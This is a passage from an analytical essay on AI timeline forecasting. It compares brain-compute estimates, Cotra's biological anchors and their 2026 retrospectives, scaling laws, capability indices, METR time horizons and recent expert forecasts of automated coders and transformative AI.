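He was too cautious about spending, though. He called an estimate of a trillion dollars a year by 2030 conservative, and AI investment alone is approaching that in 2026. Higher spending partly makes up for slower progress in price-performance. If the stock of AI chips kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the computing capacity added each year would reach $10^{26}$ operations per second in about 2035, only a few years later than he forecast. That growth is doubtful, given the power it would need.

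AI Impacts points out gaps in Kurzweil's reasoning. He compares a year's production of computers, a flow, with a stock of brains. It is also unclear why a billion times human capacity should mark the singularity, when matching human capacity in the early 2030s would not. His argument about software is weaker still. He expected scientists to learn how to write it by studying the brain, and noted that brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year, but he never showed that this would yield working software by 2029. Today's language models learned mostly from text, so if a machine does meet his 2029 date, it will do so by a method he didn't predict.

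In 2010, Kurzweil put the accuracy of his predictions at 86%, but some independent estimates were much lower, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). A single percentage is not very informative, because it gives an easy prediction about laptops the same weight as the claim about 2045.

### How much computing a brain does

In a conversation published as Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He counted a hundred trillion connections between neurons, all working at once, so his estimate implies 200 calculations per second for each connection.

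Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The one he trusts most counts the signals that pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and each passes on 0.1 to 2 signals a second. If each signal takes 1 to 100 operations, the total is between $10^{13}$ and $2 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second, close to the range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ that he finds plausible.

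The highest figure Carlsmith discusses comes from an experiment by Beniaguev and others, who trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one brain cell. The network needed seven layers and about $2 \times 10^{10}$ operations per second. Multiplied by $10^{11}$ neurons, that is $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations per second for the brain. He doubts that the brain gets that much useful computing out of its cells. A smaller network might have made the same predictions. A system can also take a supercomputer to predict, as a hurricane does, without being able to do a supercomputer's work.

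| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching operations | $10^{12}$ |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neurons | $10^{13}$ |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | $10^{14}$ |
| Kurzweil | All connections active at once | $2 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Carlsmith's plausible range | Signals through synapses | $10^{13}$–$10^{17}$ |
| Carlsmith's highest example | A deep network for every neuron | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |

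Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers.

How much this disagreement shifts the date depends on how fast the hardware grows. A tenfold higher requirement delays the date by $\ln 10 / r$ years, where $r$ is the logarithmic growth rate.

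| What grows | Growth per year | Delay per factor of ten | Delay from $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance at Moravec's rate | 2-fold | 3.3 years | 13 years |
| Price-performance of AI chips since 2023 | 1.49-fold | 5.8 years | 23 years |
| Computing used to train leading AI models | 5-fold | 1.4 years | 6 years |

When computing grows fast, a poor estimate of the brain's computing does less harm to a forecast. But all these figures are for running a mind, and training one takes far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition network that used about $10^{10}$ operations to classify a picture and $10^{19}$ to train, a billion times as many. Moravec and Kurzweil left out the computing needed for training.

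### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate the cost of training. She worked at Open Philanthropy, and the "TAI" of her title is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Her main formula is

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times KP^{\alpha}$$

Here $F$ is the computing the model performs per second of its own experience, and $P$ is the number of its parameters. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples a model of that size needs, where $\alpha$ is about 0.8. $H$ is the horizon length, the number of seconds the model has to act before it receives feedback on its performance.

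Cotra took $F$ as $10^{16}$, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human designs are usually less efficient than evolved ones. She also assumed that the number of parameters grows in proportion to $F$, so the computation needed for training grows in proportion to $F^{1.8}$. A tenfold error in the brain estimate therefore leads to a 63-fold error in the estimate of training computation.

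Horizon length was her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within a second, while one that learns to run a research project might wait a year. Her median requirement ranged from about $10^{31}$ FLOP for short horizons to $10^{38}$ for long ones. She gave short, medium and long horizons weights of 20%, 30% and 15%.

Three other anchors got the rest of the weight, apart from 10% for the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. The computing a brain does while growing up, about $10^{24}$ FLOP, got 5%. An anchor that used the size of the human genome as the number of parameters got 10%, as did one based on all the computing animal brains have done during evolution, about $10^{41}$ FLOP. Cotra thought engineers could do much better than evolution. AlphaStar, an AI that played the video game StarCraft, used less computing in training than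 the world's animal brains do in one second.

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that the combined distribution covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* defends the method as a way to set bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it. Cotra's median was 2050 until 2022, when she moved it to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, traces most of the error to software. Cotra and a later model by Tom Davidson projected that effective compute (hardware growth times software efficiency) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, compared with 10.7-fold in Epoch AI's data. Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computing, but they projected that software efficiency would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it triples. On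 a logarithmic scale, this difference explains about three-quarters of the gap in effective compute growth.

Cotra started from the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition, then lengthened it to two or three years because researchers can tune their methods to a well-defined test. This made the estimate less accurate, since even 16 months was too long. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

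A simplified version of her calculation starts from GPT-3, which took about $10^{23}$ FLOP in 2020, and lets effective compute grow at a constant rate. (Her own model has growth level off, so it gives later dates.)

| FLOP required with 2020 methods | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{31}$ (short horizon) | 2034 | 2028 |
| $10^{35}$ | 2042 | 2032 |
| $10^{38}$ (long horizon) | 2047 | 2035 |
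| $10^{41}$ (evolution) | 2052 | 2037 |

When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, it gave 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and that one bad input threw off the original forecast. That is only partly convincing. He notes that 2030 matches the current mood, but agreeing with other forecasts doesn't show that the date is right. The corrected date also depends on the uncertain software estimate, whose updated interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. With 1.5 in place of 3, the $10^{35}$ row gives 2036.

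*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computing the task requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can show that yet, because the requirement will be unknown until someone builds such a system. In the table, though, the choice of requirement moves the date by about as many years as the choice of growth rate, so correcting the growth rate alone can't fix the forecast.

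Two earlier critics fare better in Alexander's account. The blogger nostalgebraist warned that a complicated model can depend heavily on one or two guessed parameters, and named software progress as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach long before the 2050s if the current one was too slow. The new approach hasn't appeared, but his conclusion that 2050 was too late an estimate looks right.

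Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, were more sceptical than Cotra's model. In a 2022 tournament, their median forecast gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070. The model gave about 35% when run with their own inputs for hardware and spending, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Evidently the superforecasters did not believe that enough computing would produce transformative AI.

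### From the world's chips to one training run

Present-day forecasts start from measured growth in AI computing. To get from there to machine intelligence, a forecaster has to know what share of the world's capacity goes into one training run, how efficiently the software uses it, how much this raises test scores, and what the scores say about general ability. The training compute $T$ of a single run is

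$$T = C \times s \times t \times u$$

where $C$ is the world's capacity, $s$ the share assigned to the run, $t$ its length in seconds and $u$ the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve.

The training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. The capacity of AI chips has recently grown about 2.5-fold. If both rates continue, the product of share, length and utilisation has to double every year. Utilisation can't exceed 100%, and a company that trains for years finishes with an outdated model, so most of the increase has to come from the share. A run that uses 1% of the world's capacity would need all of it after

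$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 2} \approx 6.6 \text{ years}$$

At the ends of Epoch AI's interval, this becomes 9.8 and 5.3 years.

One percent is a realistic starting point for the share of the world's AI chips used by the largest training run. The largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. If an H100 sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, about 40% of its 16-bit peak, the run would take 145,000 H100s 100 days. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of roughly 11.5 million H100s by mid-2025, so the run would have used a little over 1% of them.

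Training runs would hit the limit well before one used all of the world's AI capacity, because companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's operational AI capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI's capacity had grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. At those rates, two companies with a combined 20% share would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep growing fourfold a year only if investment in AI more than doubled every year, from a base of perhaps a trillion dollars. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop then, since even flat spending adds chips every year and researchers can train new models on a fixed supply.

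Training compute may no longer be growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released some months earlier. OpenAI got a better model by putting more effort into post-training. Epoch AI has little data on closed models since early 2025, and no public estimates exist for those released in 2026. If the trend had continued from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by July 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it did.

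Anyone who combines the trend with software progress adds a second factor, whose growth rate is even less certain.

### From computing to test scores

The best evidence that more computing produces better models comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as it grows. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the loss, a number that shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It fell as a power of training compute:

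$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

where $C$ now stands for the compute of one run. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or about a million. At fivefold growth, that is nearly nine years. The returns diminish steeply, but they are regular enough for a company to estimate the loss of a large model from small ones before paying for it. Alexander says the scaling laws have mostly held since Cotra's forecast.

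Loss is only an indirect measure of a model's ability. A model that predicts text slightly better may have gained an important skill or only improved its punctuation, and the scaling law doesn't distinguish between the two. A company can use the law to predict the loss it will reach with a given amount of computing, but not whether anyone will pay for the resulting model.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes closer to measuring ability. Epoch AI built it to put results from many tests on one scale, so that it can keep rising after models have mastered the older tests. The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. This is the strongest recent evidence for extrapolation, because the score kept rising at much the same rate even as companies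 changed their methods and chips ran short.

Sceptics can answer that the trend steepened in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Alexander links a similar acceleration in other measures to models that compute for longer before they answer. Training compute doesn't include this extra work, so a forecaster who followed only training runs would have missed the cause.

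At the older rate of about 8 points a year, the best score would have reached 153 by September 2026, a level that models actually passed about a year earlier. An error of one year in three and a half is respectable by the standards of the device and traffic forecasts, but it grows if the rate keeps changing. The index's points are also arbitrary units, and nobody knows which score corresponds to a machine that can do any office job, so even a perfectly straight trend line can't be used to predict when one will arrive.

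### From test scores to general ability

METR's time horizon has a unit that is easier to interpret, the time a skilled person would need to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes with a 50% success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (2026) put it at 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The growth rate depends heavily on the start date of the data. The time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

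| Doubling time | From 320 minutes to a working month (167 hours) | To a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 35 months | 60 months |
| 131 days | 21 months | 37 months |
| 89 days | 15 months | 25 months |

Using the same tests from the same organisation, a forecaster can place the same milestone two years away or five, depending on whether they use the recent rate or the longer-term one. Those who prefer the recent rate argue that models which reason at length are a real change, so the older data describe a different technology. Their critics can reply that a temporary surge always looks like a lasting change while it is happening, and that the trend since 2024 is very uncertain because it covers such a short period. Either side could be right, but the recent rate has the better case for forecasts of a year or so, because its cause is known and still operating.

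The test may also stop giving reliable results before anyone settles the question. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos reached at least that level in early 2026. Longer projects also differ in kind from these tasks, since a person on a year-long project has to deal with unclear goals and colleagues who change their minds.

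ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, gave forecasters a bigger surprise. People can solve all of the puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, released them in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.5% for AI models. On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model. At its recent rate, AI computing capacity grew by a factor of about 1.6 over those six months, and no hardware trend predicted such a jump in the score. The same model scored 99.9% that day with software that managed its memory using OpenAI's own methods, so a change that needed no new chips added another 37 percentage points.

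Defenders of extrapolation can reasonably reply that a score confined between 0% and 100% follows an S-curve even when the underlying ability improves steadily, so its rise looks sudden in the middle. The figures fit this. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in late July, and the ratio of each score to its shortfall from 100% grew about threefold a month both from March to July and from July to September.

This helps explain the jump, but three points from different companies' models don't establish a law, and the steadiness was visible only afterwards. In March, a score of 0.5% was compatible with success in six months or in ten years. Forecasters can therefore learn little from a steady average across many tests about when machines will acquire a particular skill, and general ability requires all such skills.

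Customers' spending suggests that AI systems are useful outside tests. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, with strong demand for coding and for agents. But this is weak evidence of generality, because revenue can grow quickly while models do the same few kinds of work for more customers.

### What current forecasts extrapolate

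The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, extends METR's trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes Cotra's report as a forerunner, along with Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE, which added the effect of AI on AI research. The question in those models is how much effective compute it takes to go from automating 20% of research tasks to automating all of them. The group's own milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can take over programming at an AI company.

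The forecast's dates have moved both later and earlier. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, by January 2026 Eli Lifland's median had moved later, to early 2032, and Daniel Kokotajlo's to late 2029. In April both medians moved about a year and a half earlier, after METR's doubling time in their model fell from 5.5 months to 4. If twelve doublings remained, that change alone would account for 18 months. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of how capable an automated coder has to be, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. So the forecast depends partly on a fitted trend and partly on a judgement about where on that trend the milestone lies, as Moravec's did.

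The Forecasting Research Institute surveys people rather than fitting a curve, so respondents can decide which trends, if any, to extrapolate. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it asked when AI would outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

| Forecast | Milestone | What it extrapolates | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | METR's time horizon | about mid-2028 |
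| Lifland, April 2026 | Automated coder | METR's time horizon | about mid-2030 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals in all non-physical work | No set trend | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | Better than top professionals in all non-physical work | No set trend | 2047, if before 2100 |

The survey's dates are conditional on such AI arriving before 2100, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the chance of it arriving by 2050 is roughly 40%, so the experts' median date would be later than 2050.

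Both groups' forecasting records have weaknesses. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and superforecasters have moved far from the 3.75% chance by 2070 they gave in the 2022 tournament, even allowing for the different milestone. AI Futures reacts faster to new data, but it moved its dates by a year and a half on a few months of results, and it would presumably move them back if METR measured slower progress.

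Much of the 20-year gap exists because the forecasts are for different milestones. Programming has clear goals and quick feedback, which makes it easier to train AI for than law or management. The rest of the gap depends on what happens after the first automated coder. AI Futures expects such a coder to speed up AI research, in which case other occupations would follow within a few years. If power, chips or slow experiments hold research back, an automated coder could arrive in 2030 and a general system in 2050.
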